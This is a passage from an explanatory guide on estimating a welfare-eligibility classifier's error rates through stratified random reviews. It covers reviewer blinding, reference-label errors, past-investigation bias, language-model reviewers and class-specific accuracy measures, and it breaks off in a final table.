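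Proportional allocation estimates the share of wrong flags imprecisely. With its 60 reviews of flags, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 27 to 53 per cent, compared with about 34 to 46 per cent for the 300 reviews under equal allocation. Equal allocation is only slightly less precise on the total than the optimum, and an agency whose flags delay or stop payments could reasonably prefer it. Its weakness is the estimate of missed claims, though none of the three splits estimates these well. Even 540 reviews leave a standard error of 386 on an expected 900 missed claims.

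Olofsson and colleagues advise giving small classes more of the sample than proportional allocation would, but less than equal allocation. The optimal split here falls within that range. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest at least 50 reviews per stratum, and 75 to 150 where user's accuracy is the priority.

The agency can replace its guesses with results from a pilot of about 50 reviews per group, then work out the best split and top up each group. If 1 per cent of passed claims are ineligible, a pilot of 50 will find none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Entering zero in the formula would then assign no further reviews to the passed group, so Tyukavina and colleagues advise planners to substitute a small figure. Splitting the reviews on wrong guesses adds little to the standard error. If 3 per cent of passed claims were really ineligible, the 212 / 388 split would give a standard error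 of 850, against 828 for the best possible split. The uncertainty would be higher than expected mainly because there were more missed claims.

### How many reviews are enough

International agreements on deforestation often require a standard error of no more than 10 per cent of the estimate. Meeting that standard in the running example would take about 400 reviews in a stratified sample with optimal allocation, or about 1,350 in an unstratified random sample. A standard error of 5 per cent of the estimate would take about 1,600 reviews with the same stratified design.

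The size of the caseload has little effect on the precision of the estimate, as the 2023 results that O'Rourke reports illustrate. California investigated 134 of about 157,000 unemployment claims denied over past earnings, or less than 0.1 per cent, and Georgia investigated 146 of about 14,000, or 1 per cent. The estimated rates of improper denial were 26 per cent in California and 35 per cent in Georgia, both with standard errors of about 4 percentage points, ignoring the weekly weighting.

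Small subgroups may have too few cases for a reliable estimate. The same results include an improper denial rate of 33.63 per cent for one group in Georgia, based on just two cases. An agency that wants a figure for a particular kind of claim should make that kind a stratum before drawing the sample, or accept that the figure may be worthless.

### Missed claims in a large group

Each ineligible claim that reviewers find among the 300 sampled passed claims adds 300 to the estimated total, while each one they find among the 300 sampled flagged claims adds only 33. The agency expects to find three in the passed sample, but two or four would be quite ordinary, and either would move the estimate by 300. With equal allocation, the passed group accounts for about 77 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated total, although it contains only 13 per cent of the ineligible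 claims.

Tyukavina and colleagues give an example from a map of forest loss in Nepal. Interpreters checked 100 pixels in each of six strata. In the largest stratum, mapped as never forested, they found one pixel of forest loss. That pixel produces about 59 per cent of the variance in the estimated area of loss. Two more loss pixels, from another large stratum mapped as undisturbed forest, bring the share to 92 per cent. The stratum mapped as loss, where 85 of the 100 pixels were correct, contributes about 1 per cent.

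Omission errors can have financial consequences. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, warn that missed deforestation can make estimates so uncertain that a country cannot prove it has reduced its losses, and so cannot collect payments for the reduction. An agency that says its new classifier has cut the number of ineligible claims could face the same difficulty.

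One proposal is to split the large stable class into smaller strata. Map makers often draw a narrow buffer around the mapped losses, since most of the loss pixels they missed lie near the edges of those areas. In a caseload, the equivalent might be claims that scored just below the threshold for a flag, or claims from self-employed people, whose income is hard to establish.

Suppose the agency puts 9,000 such borderline claims into their own stratum, which turns out to contain 720 of the 900 missed claims. It reviews 264 flagged claims, 131 borderline ones and 205 of the other 81,000. The standard error of the total falls from 567 to 457. Without the split, the agency would need about 920 reviews to get the same standard error.

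If the guess is wrong and missed claims are spread evenly, the same allocation gives a standard error of 645, worse than no split at all. The estimate remains unbiased, so the agency risks only a loss of precision. Even if the guess is right, the reported interval can be too narrow. Only 180 of the 81,000 other claims are ineligible, and about six in ten samples of 205 will include none of them. The formula will then treat that large group as free of error.

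The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If reviewers check 300 passed claims and all are eligible, the formula gives a standard error of zero for that group. But if 1 per cent of passed claims were ineligible, the chance of drawing 300 eligible ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The agency therefore cannot rule out an error rate of about 1 per cent, which is 900 claims. When reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the number of reviews gives a quick upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence.

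Tyukavina and colleagues give the same warning, with upper limits on the error rate of 4.5 per cent for an error-free sample of 50 and 2.3 per cent for one of 100. These limits look too low for 95 per cent confidence, because if 2.3 per cent of labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in ten.

### The burden on claimants

Random checks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Of the 388 claimants in the optimal split whom the classifier passed, about 384 would be eligible. Checking them would find only about four ineligible claims, too few to justify the checks as a way of catching them, so the agency has to justify the checks as a way of measuring the classifier's accuracy.

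Checks can also do harm. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* tells people selected for the unemployment programme's checks that failing to respond in full can interrupt their benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Operations Guide* (2013) estimates the paperwork at 9.11 hours per investigation, including time spent searching for records. The claimant probably doesn't do most of this work, but 600 such checks would still take about 5,500 hours in total.

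Much of the checking can be done from files. In the Department of Labor's 2024 figures, investigators completed 98 per cent of their checks on payments. They interviewed fewer than 1 per cent of those claimants in person, a third by phone and nearly half by post or email, and did not interview 19 per cent. For denied claims, the share without an interview was between 41 and 56 per cent, because investigators could use agency records and contact employers instead.

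A reviewer who sees only the bank total that the classifier used cannot tell that a deposit was a loan, and will probably repeat the classifier's mistake. One phone call about the deposit may be enough to catch it. The agency could also interview a random fifth of the claimants whose cases it checked on paper, to measure what the paper checks miss.

Dropping people who do not answer would be a mistake, because they would have no chance of counting in the estimate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* reports errors in about 14 per cent of payments where the claimant answered the questionnaire and 25 per cent where they did not. Leaving out the second group would lower the estimated overall error rate from about 16 per cent to 14. The checks may cause some of the gap, since not answering can affect a claimant's eligibility.

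An agency validating a classifier does not need to copy that rule. It can keep paying people while it checks their claims and promise not to penalise anyone for failing to reply. Under the optimal split, a claimant the classifier passed has about a 1 in 230 chance of being selected. By contrast, the classifier wrongly flags about 4,000 eligible people, and most of them will have to answer questions whether or not the agency measures the classifier's errors.

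## Establishing the true answer for each sampled case

Once the agency has drawn its 600 claims, reviewers must determine the right decision on each one. Their accuracy can matter more than the size of the sample, because adding cases does not correct their mistakes. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a simulation by Radoux and Bogaert in which 100 map locations with 99 per cent correct reference labels gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 locations with 95 per cent correct labels.

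### Rules for the reviewers

The agency should write the response design as a manual, with typical cases and instructions for doubtful ones, and finish it before the first review. For an income-tested benefit, a clerk might prepare each file with the claimant's statements, the period and the legal rule, and remove anything that shows the classifier's decision. The reviewer would then gather evidence the classifier did not have, such as payslips from the employer and itemised bank statements in place of a monthly total. The reviewer would read these documents before phoning the claimant, in order to know what to ask. Finally, the reviewer would write down the facts before applying the rule, and grade confidence in the label as high or low.

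In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended fuller evidence for checks on disability decisions too, asking that reviewers listen to the hearing tapes so that they had the complete case.

The manual needs a rule for missing evidence, since an employer may have closed or a claimant may not answer. It can set a number of attempts and a deadline, after which the reviewer labels the claim on the evidence available or marks it unresolved. Marking it ineligible for lack of evidence would confuse whether the claimant met the income limit with whether she proved it. An agency may lawfully refuse a claimant who never sent a payslip, even if her income was low enough, so reviewers should record the two answers separately. The validator can then compare the classifier's output with whichever answer the classifier has to predict.

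Where the law is unclear, the reviewer asks a lawyer or policy specialist, who does not see the classifier's label either. The answer they give applies to every sampled claim that raises the same question, including those that reviewers have already labeled.

### Better evidence, separate data and no sight of the flag

Olofsson and colleagues expect reference labels to be considerably more accurate than the map. Map makers achieve this with better evidence, such as sharper images, or a better method, such as having an expert examine the images that an algorithm labelled. The CEOS protocol's highest grade for reference data requires both. A benefit reviewer who uses the same wage database as the classifier may have a better method but doesn't have better evidence.

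Reviewers also should not know which claims the classifier flagged. A reviewer who knows a claim was flagged will look harder for a problem, and may hurry through a claim that passed. Suppose reviewers who see the labels accept half of the classifier's mistakes. In the running example, 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong flags would then look correct, and 450 of the 900 missed claims would look eligible. User's accuracy for the class "ineligible" would appear to be 80 per cent instead of the true 60, and producer's accuracy 95 per cent instead of 87.

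To hide the classifier's label from reviewers, the clerk has to remove everything added to the file after the classifier ran, because a letter asking for more documents or a stopped payment would reveal that the claim was flagged. Reviewers should receive flagged and passed claims mixed together in random order. If a claimant mentions the flag on the phone, the reviewer can note it, and the validator can later check whether those claims produced different results.

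The protocol gives its top grade for independence only if the validators belong to a different organisation from the map makers. Quality control staff inside the agency would earn the middle grade, provided they could not see the classifier's labels.

### How often reviewers disagree

Experts often label the same image differently. Five trained interpreters disagreed on almost 30 per cent of cases when they sorted video images of the Brazilian Amazon into five land classes. In a larger American project, interpreters agreed 88 per cent of the time overall, 94 per cent on water and only 46 per cent on recently disturbed land. Agreement was generally lower for rare classes, which is a problem for a validator looking for rare missed claims. Agreement also overstates accuracy, because experts can agree on a wrong label, as Foody (2024) points out in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*.

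The best evidence on benefit reviewers comes from Switzerland and concerns the particularly difficult judgement of how much a person with a mental illness can still work. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in which one psychiatrist interviewed each applicant on video and three others watched the recording. All four then estimated the applicant's capacity for work, from 0 to 100 per cent, without consulting each other.

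In the first study, with 30 applicants, only 62 per cent of the pairs of estimates were within 25 points of each other. In an earlier survey of more than 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers, the largest gap that respondents would accept was typically between 10 and 20 points. For the second study, with 40 applicants, the researchers doubled the training hours and cut the average delay between training and rating from 404 days to 41. The share of pairs within 25 points rose to 74 per cent. Training was probably, but not certainly, the reason for the improvement, because the studies were not randomised and shared 15 of the recordings.

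Psychiatrists still disagreed about capacity for work when they used a structured form. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, analysed all 280 ratings from the two studies. Psychiatrists who recorded the same overall level of limitation rated capacity for work anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent. Interviews that covered the applicant's work more thoroughly led to better agreement, which is a good reason to write the interview questions into the manual.

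Reviewers probably agree more often on income or residence, where documents settle most questions. An agency can check this by having two people independently review a random part of its sample and reporting how often they agree, separately for flagged and passed claims.

### Voting and discussion

When reviewers disagree, the agency can take a majority vote or have them discuss the case. Voting works well if their mistakes are unrelated. Three reviewers who each get 10 per cent of claims wrong will produce a wrong majority on 2.8 per cent of claims if their mistakes are unrelated, but on 10 per cent if they all make the same mistakes.

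McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators*, simulated how interpreters' errors affect area estimates. In one scenario, forest covered 82 per cent of an area and each interpreter was right 90 per cent of the time. One interpreter's labels gave an estimate of 75.5 per cent. When interpreters' mistakes were unrelated, a vote among three raised the estimate to 80.3 per cent and a vote among seven raised it to 81.9 per cent. With a correlation of 0.75 between interpreters, a vote among seven gave only 77.2 per cent. McRoberts and colleagues expect high correlations among experienced interpreters who study the same images. Benefit reviewers who took the same course and read the same file are in a similar position.

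The researchers also had three interpreters label aerial photographs of a county in Minnesota and compared the majority votes with field crews' records. The two sets of labels gave estimates of forest cover that differed by only 1.5 percentage points for one map and 1 point for another. A difference of 1.5 points matters little when forest covers about 70 per cent of the land, but in the running example it would be 1,500 claims, against a true total of 6,900.

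Interpreters' mistakes can also make the usual standard error too small, by a factor of about 1.4 in simulations by McRoberts and colleagues and up to 2.3 in their Minnesota data. These figures are doubtful because the simulated factor stays near 1.4 however accurate the interpreters are, which suggests that the method counts ordinary sampling variation twice. Still, the usual formula ignores the effect a strict reviewer has on every file they handle. Tyukavina and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give each reviewer a random share of the sample. Differences between the shares beyond what chance would produce then show how much the results depend on the reviewer, and nobody has to read a file twice.

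Many map makers now have interpreters label every location alone and then discuss the ones where they differ until they agree. In a benefit case, the discussion may reveal that one reviewer found a payslip that the other two overlooked, whereas a majority vote would go against that reviewer. The drawbacks are that reviewers may defer to a senior colleague, and that nobody discusses a case on which everyone made the same mistake.

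A trial with food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, provides some evidence that discussion helps. A random half of the inspectors spent one day a week for sixteen weeks visiting restaurants in pairs, scoring violations separately and then discussing their differences. *Does Peer Review Work?*, a study of the trial, found that the pairs disagreed about identical conditions 60 per cent of the time. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, they differed on both how serious a risk was and what the health code meant. Stanford Law School reports that the programme made decisions more consistent and led inspectors to cite more violations. Greater consistency does not prove that the inspectors were right more often, but it does make a restaurant's result depend less on which inspector visits.

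With 600 claims, an agency could reasonably pay for two independent reviews of each, after which the reviewers discuss the claims they disagree on. It should keep their original labels so that it can report the disagreement. If it cannot afford two reviews of every claim, a second reviewer can check every claim that the classifier passed but the first reviewer called ineligible, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which group each claim came from.

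The agency should not limit second reviews to claims where the reviewer and the classifier disagree. Doing so would correct the reviewer's mistakes that count against the classifier but leave those that favour it, so the classifier's measured accuracy would tend to rise regardless of its true accuracy.

### What a few wrong reference labels do

Suppose the reviewers' only mistake is to label 1 per cent of the eligible passed claims ineligible, perhaps because they count a loan as income. The passed group contains 89,100 eligible claims, so about 890 of them would be labelled ineligible, on top of the 900 that really are. In a sample of 300 passed claims, only three wrong labels would have this effect. The estimate of missed claims doubles from about 900 to 1,800, and producer's accuracy for the ineligible class falls from 87 to 77 per cent, although the classifier has not changed. The same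 error rate among flagged claims would affect only 40.

The opposite mistake changes the estimate much less here. If reviewers overlooked 10 per cent of the ineligible passed claims, the estimate would fall by only 90. When a class is rare, reviewers have far more chances to include a case wrongly than to miss one.

Foody (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, used twelve simulated datasets to measure how errors in the reference labels affect accuracy estimates. When 10 per cent of the reference labels were wrong, the estimate of producer's accuracy was 18.5 per cent too low if those errors were unrelated to the map's, and 12.3 per cent too high if the two tended to be wrong in the same places. The estimates were furthest off where change was rare.

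Foody's later paper shows that even excellent reference data can produce misleading accuracy estimates. In one simulation, the reference data correctly identified 96 per cent of the water and nearly all of the land. The true producer's accuracy for water was 85 per cent, but the estimate was almost 89 per cent when errors in the map and the reference data were correlated.

Reviewers who use the same evidence as the classifier are more likely to share its errors, so checking it against their answers will tend to overstate its accuracy. For example, a vendor that checks its product against its client's database is likely to report a figure that is too high. Reviewers who gather fresh evidence are more likely to make errors unrelated to the classifier's, which will tend to understate its accuracy a little.

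### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If the validator knows how often reviewers are wrong, simple algebra can remove the effect:

true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of eligible claims that reviewers wrongly call ineligible, and b is the share of ineligible claims that they wrongly call eligible. In the example, a is 1 per cent, b is zero, and reviewers would label 1.99 per cent of passed claims ineligible. The formula gives the correct figure of 1 per cent, or 900 missed claims.

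The result is very sensitive to a. If the agency assumed that a was 0.5 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 1,350 missed claims, and at 1.5 per cent it would be about 450. To measure a with a standard error of half a percentage point, the agency would need nearly perfect labels for about 400 eligible claims. It would do better to put that effort into reviewing the sample properly from the start.

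The correction also assumes that reviewers make mistakes as often on passed claims as on the claims the agency used to measure a. A similar correction to producer's accuracy works only if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors. If both wrongly count money from a brother as income, the formula will treat the classifier's answer as correct.

Latent class analysis, a statistical method that Foody also tested, does not need perfect labels. It estimates the accuracy of several imperfect sources from the pattern of their agreement. The usual version assumes that the sources make unrelated errors, so three reviewers who misunderstood income in the same way would appear highly accurate. A safer option is to have a panel establish nearly perfect labels for a random part of the sample and use them to test whether the reviewers and the classifier make mistakes on the same cases.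 Federal staff do something similar for food assistance when they re-review part of each state's sample.

### Past investigations and appeals

Agencies already have thousands of finished investigations, but these are flawed as reference labels, as Rotterdam's welfare fraud model shows. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud. The model learned from past investigations labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and much of the training data.

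About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21 per cent of a random sample that the city investigated. Some investigations had started with anonymous tips, some targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood, and others came from the model's own selections. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, even though age was the model's most important variable. A validator who used these records as reference data would get the wrong fraud rate and learn almost nothing about the young people the model tended to score as risky.

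The label was poor even for the people it covered, because it did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. A model that flagged people who had filled in a form wrongly would score well at detecting fraud. Rotterdam's random sample would have been a much better starting point if reviewers had separated fraud from mistakes without knowing the model's scores.

Amsterdam trained a later model on past investigations too. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city then had experts re-investigate applications that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. But a reviewer who receives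 only flagged applications can easily guess what the model decided.

Appeals also have a selection problem, because many refused applicants never appeal. In 1997 GAO reported on 65 applicants whom the Social Security Administration had refused disability benefits. About 43 gave up, 22 appealed and 14 of those won. At least 22 per cent of the refusals therefore ended in an award. The figure would have been 64 per cent if those who gave up had appealed and won as often as the others, and we can't tell from the appeals where between the two it lies. A win doesn't prove that the original refusal was wrong either, because the judge may have had newer evidence.

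Appeal results also depend on the judge. *Social Security Disability*, a conference paper on these appeals, estimated that the chance of an award in a typical case could differ by up to 46 percentage points between judges from 2007 to 2015. Appeal rulings are still useful to the specialist who settles legal questions. Reviewers should not see a ruling on a sampled claim, because they would learn from it that the agency refused the claim.

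### Language models as reviewers

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend against automated reference labels for maps, and the reason also applies to claims. A language model's labels are predictions by another classifier, and the agency does not know how often they are wrong until people check them. Agencies will still want to use language models as reviewers, because the models can read a file of payslips in seconds and the strongest apply simple written rules almost without error.

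Suppose 900 of the 90,000 passed claims are ineligible, and a model reviews all 90,000. If it caught 90 per cent of the ineligible claims and wrongly labelled 5 per cent of the eligible ones, it would label about 5,270 claims ineligible, which would make it useless as a substitute for reviewers.

The model would still be very useful for dividing the sample. The agency could treat the 5,265 claims that the model flags and the other 84,735 as separate strata, and have people review random samples of 200 and 188 claims from them, respectively. The standard error for missed claims would be about 243, compared with 455 for the same 388 reviews without the model. People would supply every reference label, so the model's errors would not bias the estimate. As with the borderline claims, the reported interval could be too narrow, since about four in five samples of 188 would include none of the 90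 ineligible claims that the model did not flag.

A language model may also share the classifier's mistakes, especially if both come from the same company. Radoux and Bogaert simulated several maps with accuracies from 80 to 93 per cent, and gave each map a set of reference data that shared half its errors with that map. Each map scored highest against its own reference data, even when another map was up to 13 points more accurate. An agency that uses one vendor's model to judge competing classifiers could buy a less accurate one for the same reason.

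Giving reviewers a model's summary of the file carries a similar risk. If the summary leaves out a note that a deposit was a loan, even a careful reviewer will mislabel the case. The model can safely sort and search the documents, as long as the reviewer reads the originals.

### When there is no single right answer

All of this assumes that every claim has a right answer. Fox, a critic of the US disability system, questions whether anyone can determine disability objectively, and the Swiss psychiatrists' estimates give him some support. Officials may also have the authority to use their own judgement. Garcia-Gomez (2023) found in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* that Dutch disability assessors applied their discretion unevenly and used it more in favour of applicants with lower wages. A reviewer who strictly followed the standard calculation would count some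 of those awards as errors, although the assessors may have acted within their powers.

The objection is strong for psychiatric disability but weak for a question such as whether someone earned more than R624 in March. Most caseloads contain both kinds of question, so a validator can keep the clear cases and put the others in a separate "unresolved" class. Reviews that are unfinished at the deadline also belong in that class, because the slowest files are often the hardest and dropping them would skew the sample toward easy claims.

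The agency then reports its results both ways. Suppose reviewers check 300 flagged claims and 300 passed claims. They find that 180 of the flagged claims and 3 of the passed claims are ineligible, and they cannot resolve another 12 flagged and 6 passed claims.

| | Unresolved claims count as eligible | Unresolved claims count as ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| User's accuracy, ineligible class | 60% | 64% |
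| Missed ineligible claims | 900 | 2,700 |
| Total ineligible claims | 6,900 | 9,100 |
| Producer's accuracy, ineligible class | 87% | 70% |

The six unresolved passed claims cause most of the difference, because each represents 300 claims. If the agency can do more work on only a few files, it should choose those six. Other combinations of answers could give a producer's accuracy from 69 to 88 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

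Reporting both ways is uninformative if a large share of claims is unresolved, as might happen with psychiatric disability. In that case, the validator can have several reviewers label each claim independently, then compare how often the classifier agrees with a reviewer with how often two reviewers agree with each other. If the two rates are similar, the classifier is no more inconsistent than the staff, though it may still have the same biases.

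## Reporting errors for each class

Suppose the reviewers settle all 600 claims and find 180 ineligible claims among the 300 flagged and 3 among the 300 passed. The agency can then draw up its error table with the same weights it used to estimate the total. Each reviewed flagged claim represents 33.3 claims, and each reviewed passed claim represents 300.

### The error table

The numbers in brackets are the reviewed claims behind each estimate.

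| | Reference label: ineligible | Reference label: eligible | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 (180) | 4,000 (120) | 10,000 (300) |
| Passed | 900 (3) | 89,100 (297) | 90,000 (300) |
| All claims | 6,900 (183) | 93,100 (417) | 100,000 (600) |

Overall accuracy is the share of all claims that the classifier labelled correctly. The two rates for a single class have the same numerator and different denominators:

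user's accuracy = claims correctly put in the class / all claims the classifier put in the class

producer's accuracy = claims correctly put in the class / all claims that belong in the class

| Measure | Calculation | Weighted result | Result from raw sample counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (6,000 + 89,100) / 100,000 | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| User's accuracy, ineligible | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% | 60% |
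| Producer's accuracy, ineligible | 6,000 / 6,900 | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| User's accuracy, eligible | 89,100 / 90,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Producer's accuracy, eligible | 89,100 / 93,100 | 95.7% | 71.2% |
| Eligible claims flagged | 4,000 / 93,100 | 4.3% | 28.8% |

An analyst who forgets the weights would report that the classifier catches 98.4 per cent of ineligible claims and is right 79.5 per cent of the time overall. One figure is too high and the other too low, because the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and passed claims and the caseload does not. User's accuracy is unaffected, since it is calculated within one group, where every claim has the same weight.

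For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend publishing a table of proportions of the whole (here 6.0, 4.0, 0.9 and 89.1 per cent) rather than sample counts whenever some units were more likely to be selected than others. They also advise against "normalising" the table (rescaling it until all rows and columns have equal totals), because this would remove the information that one group is nine times the size of the other.

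Olofsson and colleagues ask for a confidence interval with each figure. User's accuracy for flags is 60 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, and the share of eligible claims flagged is between about 3.7 and 4.9 per cent. Producer's accuracy for the ineligible class is much less certain, because it depends on the three missed claims that reviewers found in a sample of 300 passed claims. The true error rate among passed claims could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or about 190 to 2,600 missed claims. Even if the estimate of 6,000 correctly flagged claims were exact, producer's accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent, so reporting it only as 87.0 per cent would imply far more precision than the sample supports.

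The agency can also calculate the rates without the table, by adding up the weights of the reviewed claims. It has to do this when the groups in the sample no longer match the labels, for example when the vendor releases a new version and the agency runs it on the same 600 claims. Suppose the new version passes 60 of the 120 eligible claims that the old one flagged, but also passes 15 of the 180 ineligible ones, and flags one of the three ineligible claims that the old one missed. That last claim keeps its weight of 300. The new version then has 5,800 correct flags out of 7,800, so its user's accuracy is 74 per cent. Its producer's accuracy is 84 per cent, but would be 80 per cent if it had missed that last claim too.

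### Why 95.1 per cent means little

Software that flagged nobody would label all 93,100 eligible claims correctly and score 93.1 per cent overall. The running example's classifier scores only 2 points more. The gap is its 6,000 correct flags minus its 4,000 wrong ones, divided by the caseload. Any classifier therefore beats "flag nobody" on overall accuracy if more than half of its flags are right, even if it makes only one flag.

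Overall accuracy can be useful when classes are of similar size. But when more than nine in ten claims are in order, it mostly measures how common those claims are.

### Who needs which figure

The classifier wrongly flagged 4,000 eligible claims. These are commission errors for the ineligible class and omission errors for the eligible class. They make up 40 per cent of the flagged claims and 4.3 per cent of the eligible ones. Both figures are correct, so a vendor can accurately quote the lower one while a welfare lawyer quotes the higher.

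For an eligible person thinking of applying, the 4.3 per cent is the risk of being wrongly flagged. Once a claim is flagged, the 40 per cent matters more, because it is the chance that the claim is valid. Caseworkers need this figure too. A caseworker who opens 50 flagged files a week should expect about 20 to be valid, and without knowing that may treat every flag as a finding.

A treasury cares more about the 900 missed claims, and so about producer's accuracy for the ineligible class. It may also prefer to count money instead of claims. If the 6,000 ineligible claims that the classifier caught were worth $1,000 each and the 900 it missed were worth $5,000 each, it would have caught 87 per cent of the ineligible claims but only 57 per cent of their value. Reviewers can record the amount at stake in each sampled claim so that the agency can estimate both figures from the same 600 reviews.

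Many benefits have more than two outcomes, such as a full award, a reduced award and no award. If the agency publishes the full table, a reader who only wants to know whether people got anything can merge the first two classes and recalculate the rates. This is one reason Tyukavina and colleagues ask map makers to publish the table along with their chosen rates.

### Kappa and F1

People often want a single number, and map makers used one called kappa for many years. It measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

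kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The classifier flags 10 per cent of claims and reviewers find 6.9 per cent ineligible. If their decisions were independent, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.069 + 0.9 × 0.931, or 84.5 per cent of claims. They actually agree on 95.1 per cent, so kappa is (95.1 − 84.5) / (100 − 84.5), or about 0.68.

Tyukavina and colleagues, citing Pontius and Millones (2011) among others, do not recommend kappa. They consider its correction for chance unnecessary and note that kappa closely follows overall accuracy. For eligibility decisions, a correctly labeled claimant gets the right decision even if random labels would often have been correct too. Flagging claims at random is not a proposed alternative, so there is little reason to measure the classifier against it.

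F1 is the usual choice in machine learning. It combines the two rates for one class:

F1 = 2 × user's accuracy × producer's accuracy / (user's accuracy + producer's accuracy)

For the ineligible class this comes to 71 per cent. F1 ignores the large number of correctly passed claims, so it does not have the weakness of overall accuracy. Its drawback, as Tyukavina and colleagues warn, is that it treats commission and omission errors as equally important. Consider a more cautious classifier for the same 100,000 claims, which flags only 4,370 of them:

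| | Running example | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims flagged | 4,000 | 370 |
| Ineligible claims missed | 900 | 2,900 |
| User's accuracy, ineligible | 60% | 92% |
| Producer's accuracy, ineligible | 87% | 58% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 71% | 71% |

The cautious classifier wrongly flags fewer than a tenth as many people as the other but misses three times as many ineligible claims. An agency would have strong reasons to prefer one or the other, yet their kappa and F1 scores are nearly the same.

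### When one error is worse than the other

Tyukavina and colleagues accept that the standard method counts all errors equally and that a user may want to weight them. Some researchers have scored global maps for a particular use, with smaller penalties for confusing similar classes. An agency can do the same by assigning a weight to each kind of error.

Suppose a missed claim costs $1,500 before the next annual check finds it, and a wrong flag costs $200 in staff time and trouble for the claimant. The running example's errors then cost $2.15 million and the cautious classifier's $4.4 million. If a flag instead stops payments for two months and claimants fall behind on rent, the harm from each wrong flag might be closer to $1,500. The running example's errors would then cost $7.35 million and the cautious classifier's $4.9 million, which reverses the ranking.

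Compared with the cautious classifier, the one in the running example makes 3,630 more wrong flags and misses 2,000 fewer ineligible claims. It does less harm only if a missed claim is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong flag. Staff also spend time on correct flags, which raises that threshold. Officials can choose between the two classifiers by judging whether the ratio of harms is above the threshold, without putting a dollar figure on either error.

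The treasury pays for missed claims, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful delays, so adding the two together is a political judgement. Publishing the unweighted counts next to the weighted ones lets readers apply their own weights.

### How the same classifier gets worse when fewer claims are ineligible

User's accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are ineligible, so it differs between real caseloads as well as between a developer's test and real use. At every base rate in the table below, the classifier catches 87 per cent of ineligible claims and flags 4.3 per cent of eligible ones.

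| Ineligible share of 100,000 claims | Correct flags | Wrong flags | User's accuracy of flags | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy if it flagged nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,696 | 3,867 | 69% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| 6.9% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| 2% | 1,739 | 4,211 | 29% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.2% | 174 | 4,288 | 4% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

When 2 per cent of claims are ineligible, seven flags in ten are wrong. The number of correct flags falls with the number of ineligible claims, but the number of wrong flags barely changes because nearly all claimants are eligible in each case. Overall accuracy rises slightly even though the flags become much less reliable.

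The range in the table is realistic. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much it overpays. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives overpayments in 2025-26 as 10 per cent of spending on Pension Credit, 8.5 per cent on Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), 2.3 per cent on the Personal Independence Payment for disabled people and 0.2 per cent on the State Pension. These figures can't be used directly in the table because they are shares of money rather than of claims, and they include eligible people who received too much. Even so, a classifier with good results on Pension Credit could overwhelm staff with wrong flags if the department moved it to the State Pension, where the overpayment rate is much lower.

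Base rates also change. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit was 9.7 per cent a year earlier. As an agency reduces ineligible claims, the share of its flags that are wrong will tend to rise, even if the software's error rates for eligible and ineligible claims stay the same. An agency that keeps the same threshold for a flag should therefore estimate user's accuracy again rather than quote last year's figure.

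### Accuracy for groups of people

When map users need an estimate for one region, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend starting with the sampled places inside it and adding more there until the estimate is precise enough. An agency can do the same for a group of claimants, such as people over 60 or people with disabilities.

The number of reviews needed for a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus d is

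n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With user's accuracy p at 60 per cent and d at 5 points, n is about 369 flagged claims for each group. The 300 flagged claims in the running example are too few even for one group. A group that makes up a tenth of them would have about 30 reviews and an interval of plus or minus 18 points. Comparing two groups takes more reviews for the same precision, because both estimates are uncertain. With 369 reviews each, the interval for the difference is about plus or minus 7 points.

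The agency also has to know who belongs to each group. If it knows this before sampling, it can draw 369 flagged claims from every group. If it has to ask people afterwards, it will need to review about 7,400 flagged claims to get 369 from a group with 5 per cent of the flags.

Groups with equal user's accuracy can still face different risks. Suppose one group makes 10,000 of the 100,000 claims but receives 2,500 of the 10,000 flags. In both this group and the rest of the caseload, 60 per cent of flags are correct and 1 per cent of passed claims are ineligible.

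| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
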